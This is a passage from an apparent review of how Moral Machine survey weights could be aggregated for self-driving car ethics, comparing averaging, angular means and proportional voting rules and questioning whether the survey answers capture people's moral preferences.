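The minority wins fewer disputes at wide angles because opposing weights cancel. If a 70% majority and a 30% minority have exactly opposite weights, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the majority's weights, so it ranks alternatives exactly as the majority does and the majority wins every dispute. Small minorities lose the most in proportion to their size. At 150 degrees, a minority of 10% wins about 2% of disputes, one of 40% wins about a quarter, and one of 49% wins 47%.

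Averaging still treats the minority better than a separate vote on each dilemma would. In such a vote, 70% of respondents would outvote the other 30% every time they disagreed, whatever the angle. Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often their system agreed with a vote among the fitted models, so a high score doesn't show that the system is fair to minorities. With two uniform groups, a system with a perfect score would side with the majority in every dispute.

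The exact percentages depend on the symmetric distribution, and most dilemmas on the Moral Machine website don't fit it because they isolate one contrast. In the example, if the only contrast is between pedestrians and passengers, the averaged weight of 0.44 favours the pedestrians, and the majority wins. If only age differs, the averaged weight of 0.15 favours the young, as the minority wants, but the majority doesn't care about age, so there is no dispute. A set of such dilemmas would give the minority no disputed wins, instead of 12.5%.

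Real groups are also less uniform than those in the model. Feffer and colleagues chose uniform groups to make the mechanism clear. They state that the problem persists when members of a group differ, but they don't calculate how large it would be.

### What if people misreport their weights?

Feffer and colleagues next let each group report false weights to bring the average as close as possible to its true weights. They prove that the majority can always get exactly the result it wants.

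Suppose the groups are 90 degrees apart, with true weights of (1, 0) for the majority and (0, 1) for the minority. Honest reports give an average of (0.7, 0.3). If the majority instead reports (0.90, −0.43), the average is

0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0),

which points in the same direction as the majority's true weights. The majority has pretended to dislike the minority's feature just enough to cancel the minority's contribution. It can do this against any report, because its own contribution to the average is larger.

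The minority has much less power. If its share of the population is α, it can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most

arcsin(α / (1 − α)),

which is 25.4 degrees for a minority of 30%. If the majority is honest, the minority achieves this by reporting weights 115.4 degrees from the majority's. A minority whose true angle is 90 degrees has to exaggerate to do so. One whose true angle is 150 degrees has to moderate its report, so that less of it cancels, and this raises its share of disputes from 12.5% to 17%.

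When both groups misreport, the question is whether their reports ever settle down. In a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, neither group can do better by changing its own report. Any such equilibrium must give the majority its true weights, since the majority could otherwise change its report and get them. The majority therefore wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true weights is less than

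180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)).

For a 30% minority the limit is 154.6 degrees, so the groups in the example, at 150 degrees, have an equilibrium. The majority reports weights that lean 25.4 degrees away from the minority, and the minority pulls the average back as far as it can, which brings it exactly to the majority's true weights. Above the limit, the minority would do better by pulling the average round the other side, the majority would respond, and the two groups would keep changing their reports indefinitely. The limit falls as the groups become more equal in size, to about 125 degrees for a minority of 45%.

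Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to misreport their preferences. They clicked on pictures, never saw their weights and had no real decision to influence. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group could misreport effectively without coordinating if each knew the direction of the average and the size of the groups. But one respondent among a million hardly moves the average, and so gains almost nothing by working out the best false report. Manipulation is more likely if an organised campaign recruits respondents, or if a few stakeholders set the weights and know one another's views.

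### Medians and a randomly chosen respondent

Feffer and colleagues consider replacing the average with a coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each weight separately and is usually less affected by extreme reports. In the two-group model, neither group gains by misreporting under this rule. But the majority supplies more than half of the values for every feature, so the median is always the majority's weight, and the minority loses every dispute even when everyone reports honestly.

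The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported weights. If there are two groups and everyone within each group reports the same weights, it also equals the majority's weights. Feffer and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, it can reward people for reporting false weights.

Their other candidate is randomised dictatorship, which draws one respondent at random and uses that person's weights. Lying can't help anyone, because a respondent's report matters only if that respondent is drawn, and then it alone sets the weights. A 30% minority has a 30% chance of supplying the weights, so on average it wins 30% of disputes.

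How fair this method is depends on when the draw takes place. A single draw for a whole fleet of cars would let one group win every dispute for as long as the weights remained in use. A new draw for every dilemma would split the disputes almost exactly 70 to 30, but two identical emergencies could end differently. Economists have objected that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. Feffer and colleagues add that an autonomous vehicle's ethics may be too important for one person's preferences to decide. They doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile conflicting values and recommend that people also discuss their disagreements.

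### Averaging angles

In a reply to this work, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, show that a single fixed set of weights can give minorities a proportional share. They replace the ordinary average with the angular mean, the direction θ that minimises

α₁ × angle(θ, θ₁)² + α₂ × angle(θ, θ₂)² + …,

where θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the groups' weights and α₁, α₂ and so on are their shares of the population. The ordinary average solves the same problem with straight-line distances between the tips of the arrows in place of angles.

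In the 150-degree example, let t be the angle between the angular mean and the majority's weights. The angular mean minimises 0.7t² + 0.3(150 − t)², which is smallest when 0.7t = 0.3(150 − t), so t = 45 degrees. The minority then wins 45 / 150, or 30%, of disputes. With two groups and symmetric alternatives, the share of disputes the minority wins always equals its share of the population.

As a result, the majority gets its way less often. If the system used the majority's weights, the average member of the population would agree with 75% of its decisions. Agreement falls to 71% with the ordinary average and 65% with the angular mean, because each dispute that the minority wins pleases 30% of people instead of 70%. Whether this is fair depends on whether a group should have a share of the outcomes or only an equal vote on each of them.

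The angular mean can also produce weights that nobody holds. In the example it is (0.71, 0.71), which gives youth more weight than either the minority (0.50) or the majority (0) does. The effect is stronger when the groups are exact opposites and disagree only about pedestrians and passengers. The angular mean must then lie 54 degrees from the majority's weights, for example at (0.59, 0.81). Its largest weight is on a feature that neither group cares about, and this feature in effect settles disputes like a lottery, with the minority winning 30% of them. Many directions satisfy the formula equally well in this case, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule has to choose between them.

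For more than two groups, Baharav and colleagues define individual proportionality, which requires each group to agree with at least as large a share of the rule's pairwise comparisons as its share of the population. They prove that the angular mean meets this standard in the long run for any number of groups and features if the alternatives have a spherically symmetric distribution. Since agreement is 1 − φ / 180, they need only show that the angular mean is never more than (1 − α) × 180 degrees from a group with population share α. For a group of 30%, the limit is 126 degrees. If the angular mean were beyond a group's limit, another point on the far side of the group, on the great circle through both, would have a smaller sum of squared angles, which contradicts the definition of the angular mean.

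This standard counts all comparisons, including those on which everyone agrees, so it is easier to meet than a fair share of disputes:

| Angle between the groups | Decisions the minority agrees with, ordinary average | Decisions the minority agrees with, angular mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 63% | 65% |
| 120° | 47% | 53% |
| 150° | 27% | 42% |
| 180° | 0% | 30% |

When the majority's and minority's weight vectors are 90 degrees apart, the ordinary average sides with a 30% minority in less than 30% of the cases where the groups disagree. Across all cases, though, it agrees with the minority more than twice as often as individual proportionality requires. It falls below that standard only when the two groups' weights point in nearly opposite directions.

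The guarantee is also weak for people with unusual weights. It applies to people whose weights are identical, so if 1.3 million respondents all differ slightly, each is guaranteed to agree with only one comparison in 1.3 million. The theorem guarantees no more to a large bloc of people with similar but not identical weights, although they may well do better in practice.

The angular mean doesn't remove the reward for false reports either, since the theorem takes the reported weights as given. When the groups are 90 degrees apart and both report honestly, the angular mean is 27 degrees from the majority's weights. If the majority instead reports weights that lean 38.6 degrees away from the minority, the reports are 128.6 degrees apart. The angular mean is 30% of the way along this arc, or 38.6 degrees from the majority's report, so it matches the majority's true weights.

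### Fairness within one decision

A long-run guarantee allows a group to lose badly on one occasion if it does better on others. Baharav and colleagues therefore also ask whether a rule can be proportional within each batch. A batch is a set of items that the rule ranks together, such as ten organisations that could receive a delivery in a food-donation system, or the two alternatives in a Moral Machine dilemma.

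With two alternatives and two opposed groups, one group must lose. Larger batches of alternatives allow compromise, but a fixed set of weights can't always produce it. Suppose one third of voters rank three items a, b, c and the other two thirds rank them c, b, a. If the items lie on a straight line in feature space, with b between a and c, any set of weights that separates them will produce one of these two orders. One group then agrees with all three pairwise comparisons and the other with none. The order b, c, a would be proportional, because it matches the larger group on two pairs and the smaller group on one, but no set of weights can produce it.

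Baharav and colleagues use nearly straight arrangements of this kind to prove that no fixed set of weights can guarantee proportionality in every batch, or even on average over batches. They also prove that the shortfall shrinks as batches grow. For two groups, one with 30% of the population, their upper bound on the shortfall is 0.88 for batches of ten items and 0.09 for batches of a thousand, on a scale where 1 is a group's full entitlement. In their experiments, the actual shortfall shrank much faster than the bound. Larger batches are useful for ranking long lists, but this improvement is of little help when a car has only two options.

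A rule without fixed weights can treat minorities more fairly within a batch. Proportional Sequential Borda builds a ranking from the top down, repeatedly choosing the Borda winner and then reducing the influence of the voters who contributed most to that choice. Every group then agrees with at least its share of the comparisons in every batch, rounded down to a whole number. With two alternatives there is only one comparison, so any group smaller than the whole population is guaranteed no agreement.

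### The test on Moral Machine weights

Baharav and colleagues tested five rules on weights from the Moral Machine. The voters were 137 countries with at least 1,000 responses each, and every country had an equal share. For each country, they fitted a single logistic model to all the responses, with 20 features for the characters and four for the circumstances. They then applied the rules to 2,000 random batches of ten items, drawn evenly from all directions rather than from the website's real dilemmas.

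They scored each rule by its worst-off country. A score of 1 means this country agrees with exactly its proportional share of the comparisons, 1/137 or 0.7%. The per-batch rows use the worst-off country in each batch, which can differ between batches.

| Weights | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Geometric median | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 features, long run | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
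| All 24 features, per batch | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Two features, long run | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Two features, per batch | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 26 |

On the full set of features, all five rules scored 111, meaning that even the worst-off country agreed with 111 of the 137 comparisons (81%). The choice of rule made no difference because the countries' weights were similar. The angle between two countries' weights averaged 21 degrees and was at most 54. The ordinary average and the angular mean were only 0.03 degrees apart.

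Baharav and colleagues also prove that the two means are similar whenever voters have similar weights. For example, if every voter's weights lie within 20 degrees of some common direction, the means can differ by at most 3.4 degrees.

To see what happens when voters disagree, the researchers kept only the two features that made the angles between countries vary most. For the Moral Machine, these were the numbers of large women and male executives. The average angle rose to 80 degrees, and some countries were now exact opposites. The ordinary average fell below the proportional share, while the angular mean stayed above it. But the angular mean's score of 1.9 means that the worst-off country agreed with the result in only 1.4% of comparisons, so a rule can pass this test and still overrule a country almost every time. Under Proportional Sequential Borda, the worst-off country agreed in 22%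 of comparisons.

The angular mean's advantage also depends on the countries' shares. When Baharav and colleagues gave the countries random shares instead of equal ones, the ordinary average scored 2.4 on the two features in the long run, and the angular mean scored 1.5. Only the ordinary average's per-batch score of 0.7 fell below the proportional share, although they describe the ordinary average as falling below it here. The angular mean's per-batch score was 1.1.

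A harder test used small groups of voters whose views on the two features were especially far apart. The scores of the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda rose roughly in line with the number of voters, while the scores of the other three rules stayed near 1 and often fell below it. This test wasn't possible with all 24 features because no group of countries disagreed enough. The angular mean also stayed proportional on the two-feature data when the items were no longer symmetric.

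Individual respondents may not be as alike as the 137 countries are. Pooling a country's answers hides the disagreements within it, so the views of a minority that exists in every country might not appear in any of the 137 sets of weights. Individuals seem to differ much more than countries in Baharav and colleagues' other data, where each voter is one person. The average angle was 62 degrees among 19 participants in the food-donation project and 57 degrees among 404 people who judged kidney patients. Some of this spread is error from fitting weights to one person's answers, and the tasks differed from the Moral Machine's. With about 13 answers per Moral Machine visitor, it is hard to tell how much respondents differ, and therefore how much averaging disadvantages minorities among them.

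### Keeping track of who has won before

A fixed set of weights ignores earlier decisions. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) study rules that take them into account, giving a group that has often lost more influence over later decisions. Roughly, these rules must ensure that if a share α of the voters agrees in every round, those voters are satisfied with at least a share α of the decisions.

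Proportional Approval Voting is one rule that meets this requirement. A voter's first satisfactory decision adds 1 to the total score, the second adds 1/2, the third adds 1/3 and so on, and the rule selects the series of decisions with the highest total. Suppose 70 voters and 30 voters want opposite outcomes in each of ten decisions. The rule gives the larger group seven decisions and the smaller group three, whereas a separate majority vote on each decision would give the larger group all ten. An eighth decision for the larger group would add 70/8 = 8.75 to the total but remove the 30/3 = 10 from the smaller group's third.

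This rule requires every voter's preferences in every decision in advance, which is impossible for emergencies on the road. The Method of Equal Shares requires only the number of decisions. Sequential Phragmén requires no information about the future. It assigns each decision a load that its supporters share, and favours voters who have carried little load so far.

Chandak and colleagues tested these rules on the Moral Machine with countries as voters. They fitted a separate Plackett-Luce model for each of the 197 countries and territories with more than 100 responses, because a model fitted to one respondent's 13 answers would be inaccurate. They cite Kim and colleagues' paper as finding that grouping by country improves accuracy, but that paper did not test this. For comparison, they also trained one combined model on 100 responses from each country.

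The test had 100 rounds with 100 alternatives each, and every country voted for the alternative with the highest value under its model. Chandak and colleagues generated alternatives on which the countries disagreed, because random ones usually produced very similar preferences, as the small angles in Baharav and colleagues' data would suggest.

The combined model chose the same alternative as a simple vote for the most popular one in 84% of rounds, and countries' satisfaction was almost identical under the two methods. Five rules that aim at proportionality, including the three above, spread satisfaction much more evenly and left the countries near the bottom more satisfied. Chandak and colleagues conclude that a model trained on pooled answers favours the majority even when every country contributes the same number of answers. Their conclusion extends the concern about averaging to systems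 that never fit individual weights.

Greater equality need not lower average satisfaction much. Chandak and colleagues also applied the rules to ballots from American elections in which people voted on many offices and proposals at once. Proportional Approval Voting distributed satisfaction more equally than the usual method did, and average satisfaction was almost the same.

If cars used a rule that takes past decisions into account, two identical emergencies could end differently, as they could with the random draw. The outcome would depend on which group had won earlier disputes, so every car would need access to a shared record of past decisions. Chandak and colleagues also point out that no proportional rule of this kind can fully prevent people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. They do not claim that their results justify automating moral decisions.

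### A minority veto

A minority may care more about preventing the outcomes it finds worst than about winning its share of decisions. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should accept at all, leaving the final choice to a later stage. Each voter reports how much they value each option and whether they find it acceptable. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it harms a minority disproportionately, or because a clearly better option exists.

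To protect minorities, they adapt the proportional veto core, a concept from voting theory that lets a group block a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. In their version, a group with a share s of the voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and prefer more than a share 1 − s of the options to it. With ten options, for example, a minority of 30% can block an option that all its members find unacceptable and rank among their two worst, because each of them prefers at least eight others.

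A veto of this size may still let through an option that most people reject. Dong and colleagues therefore also propose a version in which a minority's blocking power depends on how many voters accept the option it opposes. They compared several such rules on five datasets covering political elections, evaluations of ethical AI and moral decisions. Rules that do not guarantee one of the three protections violated it on every dataset.

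In a dilemma with only two options, this veto gives a minority no power. A group trying to block one option can prefer only the other to it, which is half of the options, so the group needs more than half of the voters. A minority could use the veto only at an earlier stage, for example if people chose among many general policies for how cars should behave.

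## Do the answers measure what people morally prefer?

Every rule for combining weights takes the weights as given, but their accuracy depends on the clicks used to estimate them. Those clicks reflect respondents' values, but they also depend on which answers the website allows and who chose to visit, and the same person might answer differently on another day. Researchers have studied these influences separately, some with questions about cars and others with dilemmas about kidney patients.

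### No way to ask for equal treatment

A respondent choosing between three men and three women on the Moral Machine website can't say that the car should ignore people's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave people that option. They used Prolific, an online research panel, to recruit samples that roughly matched the United States and the United Kingdom in age, gender and ethnicity. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 2,352 participants.

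Bigman and Gray randomly divided these participants into two groups and asked both about eight characteristics, one at a time. The first group had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill children to save elderly people or the reverse. The second group could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women over men, while 97.9% of the second group wanted men and women treated equally. Equal treatment was the second group's most common answer to every question except the one about saving more or fewer people, and about 80% chose it for children and the elderly.

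A logistic choice model fitted to the first group's answers would give sex a large weight, a difference in value of about 2.0, although almost nobody in the second group wanted sex to count. A forced choice shows which way people lean but not whether they think the car should act on it. Bigman and Gray imagine that the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

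People may have chosen the equal-treatment answer because it was the only one without the word "kill". In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the characteristic. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obey the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose between a car that decided only by circumstances, such as the number of lives and whether it had to swerve, and one that also considered features such as age, gender and status. Most (89.9%) chose the first.

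Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who designed the website, replied in the same issue of *Nature*. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they accept that respondents could not explicitly ask for equality, but they think the wording in the new studies favoured it. A car that treats children and elderly people equally could also be described as one that should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They note that the more neutral wording of the second study had already reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

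They also published data from an optional page after the 13 dilemmas. It had nine sliders, one for each preference, and respondents could ask for equal treatment by moving a slider to the middle. The final positions for 585,531 users confirmed the strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally. For sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving, the most common position was the middle, which is consistent with the weak preferences that Awad and colleagues had estimated from the dilemmas. The slider and dilemma results clearly differed only on social status, where users had spared executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but asked for equality on the slider.

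The sliders were also biased, because each one started at an estimate of the user's preference from the dilemmas. People who had just spared the young had to contradict their own choices to reach the middle. Awad and colleagues partly address this by showing that the pattern is the same among users who moved the relevant slider. The survey question may be biased in the other direction, since equality is the respectable answer.

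Despite these biases, the methods agree on several points. People want the number of lives to count, and when asked directly, few want status or sex to count. Lawful crossing also has some support. The methods disagree mainly about age, since slider responses favour the young while most of Bigman and Gray's participants favour equality.

The reply also argues that respondents who objected to counting age could have ignored it and decided each dilemma on other grounds, and that if millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. But the AMCE is an average, so it can be well above zero even if many respondents ignore age. Suppose a share q of respondents always spare the young, and the rest ignore age and so spare the young half the time. The young then survive in q + (1 − q)/2 of the dilemmas and the old in (1 − q)/2, so the AMCE is q. The measured value of 0.49 is therefore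 compatible with 51% of respondents, or more than a million people, ignoring age completely.

Researchers could look for such a division in the existing data, because each session has two dilemmas about age. If every respondent had the same chance of sparing the young, about 75%, then 56% of respondents would spare them both times. In the divided population, 62% would. A figure above 56% would show that respondents differ, but not that some ignore age on principle.

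To learn whether people think a feature such as sex should count at all, the website would have to add a third button to each dilemma. Collecting more answers to the old question wouldn't help. The choice model would also have to change, because a simple version would treat the third answer as a sign that the two sides have nearly equal value, when the person may instead feel strongly that sex must never count. A better model would first estimate whether a person allows a feature to count, and then how much it counts.

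### Who visited the website

Most visitors were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. About 70% of the respondents who gave their details were male, so a plain average of everyone's weights gives men more than twice the influence of women. If the average weight on sparing women were 0.2 among men and 0.6 among women, the overall average would be 0.32 on the website and 0.40 in a population with equal numbers of men and women. The number of respondents also varied by country, from 101 to 448,125 among the 130 countries in the main comparison.

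Awad and colleagues tested how much this matters by reweighting the American respondents who had completed the survey. They divided these respondents into 300 cells, using six age bands, two sexes, five income levels and five education levels, and compared each cell's share of the sample with its share of the population in census data. If older women with low incomes make up 1% of the sample and 4% of the population, for example, each of their answers counts four times. Twenty cells had no respondents, but these cover less than 4% of the population. Reweighting hardly changed the results, except for the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. The order of the five strongest preferences stayed the same.

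This method corrects only for characteristics that the researchers measured. It assumes that a retired woman who seeks out a website about self-driving cars judges like a retired woman who doesn't, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. They would also have to repeat the analysis for the other 129 countries and, for the world as a whole, decide what counts as a representative sample. Equal shares for all countries would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while shares based on population would let a few large countries dominate.

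They suggest that the sample may still represent the people most interested in driverless cars and most likely to buy them early. That may be useful to a manufacturer, but the cars will also share the road with pedestrians who will never buy one.

Bigman and Gray's first group provides better evidence, because its members did not seek out a website about self-driving cars. Their forced choices still closely matched the worldwide results of the Moral Machine. When Bigman and Gray added an option for equality, the results for most characteristics changed completely. This suggests that self-selection distorts the Moral Machine's results less than the lack of that option does.

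The match covers only average preferences in two Western countries, not the weights of individuals. The panel also consisted of volunteers who take surveys for money, and it had slightly too few older people. The American sample had 328 participants over 58, while a representative sample would have had 467.

More visitors of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but not more representative, and a different model can't recover the views of people who never took part. Recruiting random samples would solve the problem, with far fewer people than the Moral Machine had. Awad and colleagues didn't use random samples because testing nine attributes at once in representative samples from hundreds of countries would have been close to impossible. A study in one country would be easier, especially if it tested fewer attributes.

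### The same question on different days

The website's estimates rest on the assumption that a person would judge the same dilemma the same way throughout a session. The averages hardly change during a session, but they can also stay stable if equal numbers of people change their minds in each direction. The website's data can't show how often people change their minds, because almost nobody sees the same dilemma twice.

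Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured the stability of people's moral choices in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, using a different life-and-death dilemma in which two patients need the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. Three of these pairs were meant to be easy and three controversial.

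In the first study, patients differed in years of life gained, child dependents, past drinking and serious crimes. The second study varied years gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. Many participants dropped out, and the results cover only those who gave at least half of the requested answers: 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of times a participant chose the patient they favored more often, so someone who picks the same patient in eight of ten sessions is 80% stable. Stability was at least 99% for the easy pairs. Participants changed their answers to controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time according to the paper's abstract, and 10% to 14% of the time in the detailed results for the four pairs on which participants actually disagreed. Some participants never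 changed their answer to a controversial pair, while others chose each patient equally often. Only five of the 52 participants in the second study were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

These percentages make people look more consistent than a simple repeat test would. A person who is 86% stable would give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Difficulty seems to explain the unstable answers better than haste does. In the second study, participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted weights to each participant's answers and calculated the difference in value between the two patients. For the controversial pairs, participants were less stable when this difference was small, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the size of the difference.

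The choice model predicts this, so changed answers alone are not a sign that the model is wrong. They are a greater problem if the weights change from day to day. To look for such changes, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

| Average agreement between two models | First study | Second study |
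|---|---|---|
| Same participant, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different participants | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Simulated participant with a fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The simulated participant is perfectly consistent, so the missing 11 or 12 points in the last row come from fitting a model to one session's answers. Real participants fall another seven to nine points short, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide. Random inconsistency in close cases could also produce some of this gap, because the simulated participant makes no random choices.

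They also find it surprising that people agree with themselves only about six points more than with others. This comparison understates how consistent people are, because the models compared across participants used all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while the models compared within one participant used about 60 answers each and therefore contain more error.

Instability limits how accurate any model can be. If a person shown the same pair many times chooses patient A 86% of the time, the best possible model always predicts A and is right 86% of the time. Average stability is therefore the highest accuracy any model can reach on these questions. In the second study, that limit is 86% to 88% for the controversial pairs, over 99% for the easy ones, and 93% for all six together. The true limits are slightly lower because chance makes people look more stable than they are. For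 example, someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would appear 59% stable on average, rather than 50%.

The limit on accuracy for the Moral Machine is unknown and depends on how many of its dilemmas are close. A model with individual weights could exceed the 80.4% ceiling that Agrawal and colleagues estimated, but it couldn't reach 100%. If the limit were 90%, a model with 76% accuracy would be 65% of the way from guessing to the limit, compared with 52% if the limit were 100%.

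Random mistakes also pull average results towards an even split, so they don't simply cancel in a large population, as Noothigattu and colleagues expect. If 75% of people really prefer to spare the young and everyone gives the opposite answer 10% of the time, the observed share is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. The gap between young and old shrinks from 50 points to 40, however many people take part. The average still favours the young, but a preference that people find hard to apply will look weaker than it is.

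All of this evidence comes from small groups of Americans who judged kidney patients and had no stake in the outcome. Boerstler and colleagues warn that results might be very different for choices about vehicles. They cite an earlier study, closer to the Moral Machine, in which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 8% to 20% of participants changed their judgments about trolley-style dilemmas. Answers about cars are probably also unstable when the choice is close, but the percentages may differ.

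Repeating some dilemmas would solve much of this problem. If researchers asked two or three of them twice in a session, or invited respondents back a week later, they could estimate how consistent each person is and tell whether an answer that the model failed to predict was noise or a sign of a missing feature. Leaving out the close dilemmas would make the answers more stable but less informative. In a logistic model, the information an answer gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the choice. A choice with a probability of 50% is therefore about five times as informative as one with a probability of 95%.

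### Reasons behind the choice

Two people can make the same choice for different reasons, and a weight does not show which reason each person had. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which features of a patient should matter, judged three pairs of patients and gave their reasons. People had often changed their answers on two of these pairs in the study by Boerstler and colleagues.

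Many participants reasoned in ways that don't fit a weighted sum. Ten of the 20 applied thresholds to a feature or otherwise transformed it before using it. One counted only whether a patient had dependents, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. In an additive model, the second child adds as much value as the first. Some participants ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, when they thought dialysis became dangerous.

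Other participants described interactions between features, which additive weights also miss. Two thought dependents should count only if they, or the patient, were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar.

Some participants ranked the features and moved down the list only when the patients were close on the features above. One looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were similar. This sounds like a large weight on years and a small one on dependents, but it can produce choices that no set of weights can reproduce. Suppose a person chooses the patient who would gain more years if the difference is over five years, and otherwise chooses the one with more dependents:

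| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

A and B are only four years apart, so the person chooses A, who has more dependents. For the same reason, the person chooses B over C. But A and C are eight years apart, so the person chooses C over A. No model that gives each patient a separate value, even a neural network, can match all three choices, because it would have to value A above B, B above C, and C above A. A network would have to process both patients together, as the network of Agrawal and colleagues does with the two sides of a car dilemma.

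The reasons also matter when a model has to predict choices in new situations. Participants who favoured patients with long waits said that the patient's need was urgent, that the patient had suffered on dialysis, or that people should take turns. All three reasons produce a positive weight on waiting time. But if a doctor reports how urgent each case is, someone who used waiting time as a sign of urgency may stop caring about it, while someone who believes in taking turns will not. Respondents on the Moral Machine could likewise spare a girl because she has more years ahead of her or because children deserve special protection. These reasons would lead to different choices if she had a fatal illness.

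Some participants were still forming their preferences. Four of the 20 changed an opinion during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments. One participant first called a patient's ability to work irrelevant but later began to use it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A model fitted to that person's earlier answers would accurately describe a view the person gave up after a few minutes' thought.

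The interviews also provide some support for weights. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, many said that assigning weights to features best matched their own method. They could say which features mattered more but couldn't give precise numbers. A weighted sum may therefore be a reasonable approximation even for people who sometimes depart from it. People's explanations are imperfect evidence, since people may invent a tidy rule after making a choice for other reasons.

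Twenty interviews can show that these ways of reasoning exist, but not how common they are. The participants also had much longer to think than most visitors to a website, and people are more likely to apply thresholds to features such as years on a waiting list than to a row of icons. Still, two of the patterns that Agrawal and colleagues found in the car data look similar. Their model needed a contrast between old and young that doesn't depend on how many people there are, much as the participant who focused on dependents considered only whether a patient had any. It also needed an interaction between a child's illegal crossing and the presence of an adult.

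A more flexible model can represent thresholds and interactions, but fitting one for each person would take far more than 13 answers. Researchers would still not know the reasons for people's choices. To learn those, they have to ask people, or design pairs of dilemmas in which different reasons lead to different choices. Interviews and discussion could also give people time to settle on a view before researchers model it.

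### Certain deaths and uncertain risks

The dilemmas leave no doubt about who the characters are or who will die. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but say it was necessary to keep the project manageable. Visitors could design their own scenarios in a separate part of the website, which had symbols for injuries and unknown outcomes, but the dilemmas used to measure preferences included only deaths.

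Azim Shariff, one of the website's designers, told Inside Science that driverless cars will rarely face a choice between lives but will constantly shift risk from some people to others. For example, a car does this whenever it decides how much room to leave a cyclist.

An engineer would need an extra assumption to apply the fitted weights to such decisions. The simplest is to multiply each value by its probability. In the earlier example, a child had a value of 1.5 and an adult 1.0. Suppose a car can pass close to a child, with a 10% risk of killing them, or close to an adult, with a 20% risk. The expected losses are 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15 and 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.20, so the car should pass close to the child. The same method would handle uncertainty about who is on the road. If the car assigns a 60% probability to a figure being a child and 40% to its being an adult, the figure's value is 0.6 × 1.5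 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.3.

Respondents might reject both calculations because they refuse to expose a child to any avoidable danger, want to spread risk evenly, or treat anyone who might be a child as one. The website's answers can't show whether they would, because all of its probabilities are zero or one. The answers also don't show how many broken legs would be as bad as one death. The calculations also treat a weight as an amount of value, although the weights describe only how people choose.

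The way the website presents its dilemmas may also affect the answers. Respondents see a still picture from above, with no time limit and no sense of being in the car. Computers show both outcomes side by side, while phones show one at a time. Awad and colleagues found only modest differences between the two displays, in the strength of preferences but not their direction. But both displays use the same icons, so this comparison is weak evidence about how people would judge a moving scene.

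Preferences may also change once autonomous cars have killed people. Awad and colleagues expect the debate to shift then from abstract victims to identified ones, and describe their results as a baseline for measuring changes in preferences. Earlier research by the Moral Machine's designers found no strong effect when the victims were relatives instead of strangers, but it covered only Americans.

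Studying how people weigh risk requires new questions, because even millions more answers to the existing dilemmas would provide no information about it. For example, the child could have a 10% chance of death in one version and a 90% chance in another, while the adult's risk stays the same. If people multiply value by probability, the child's risk should count nine times as much in the second version. A choice model could then estimate how probability affects value instead of assuming it. To test realism, researchers could show the same people the same dilemmas as icons and in a driving simulator or virtual reality, then check whether one set of weights predicts both sets of choices.

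## Should public preferences decide whom a vehicle spares?

Even if these studies showed exactly what everyone prefers, somebody would still have to decide how to use the results. A modest view is that the people who write rules for cars should take the public's preferences into account. A much stronger view is that those preferences should determine what the cars do.

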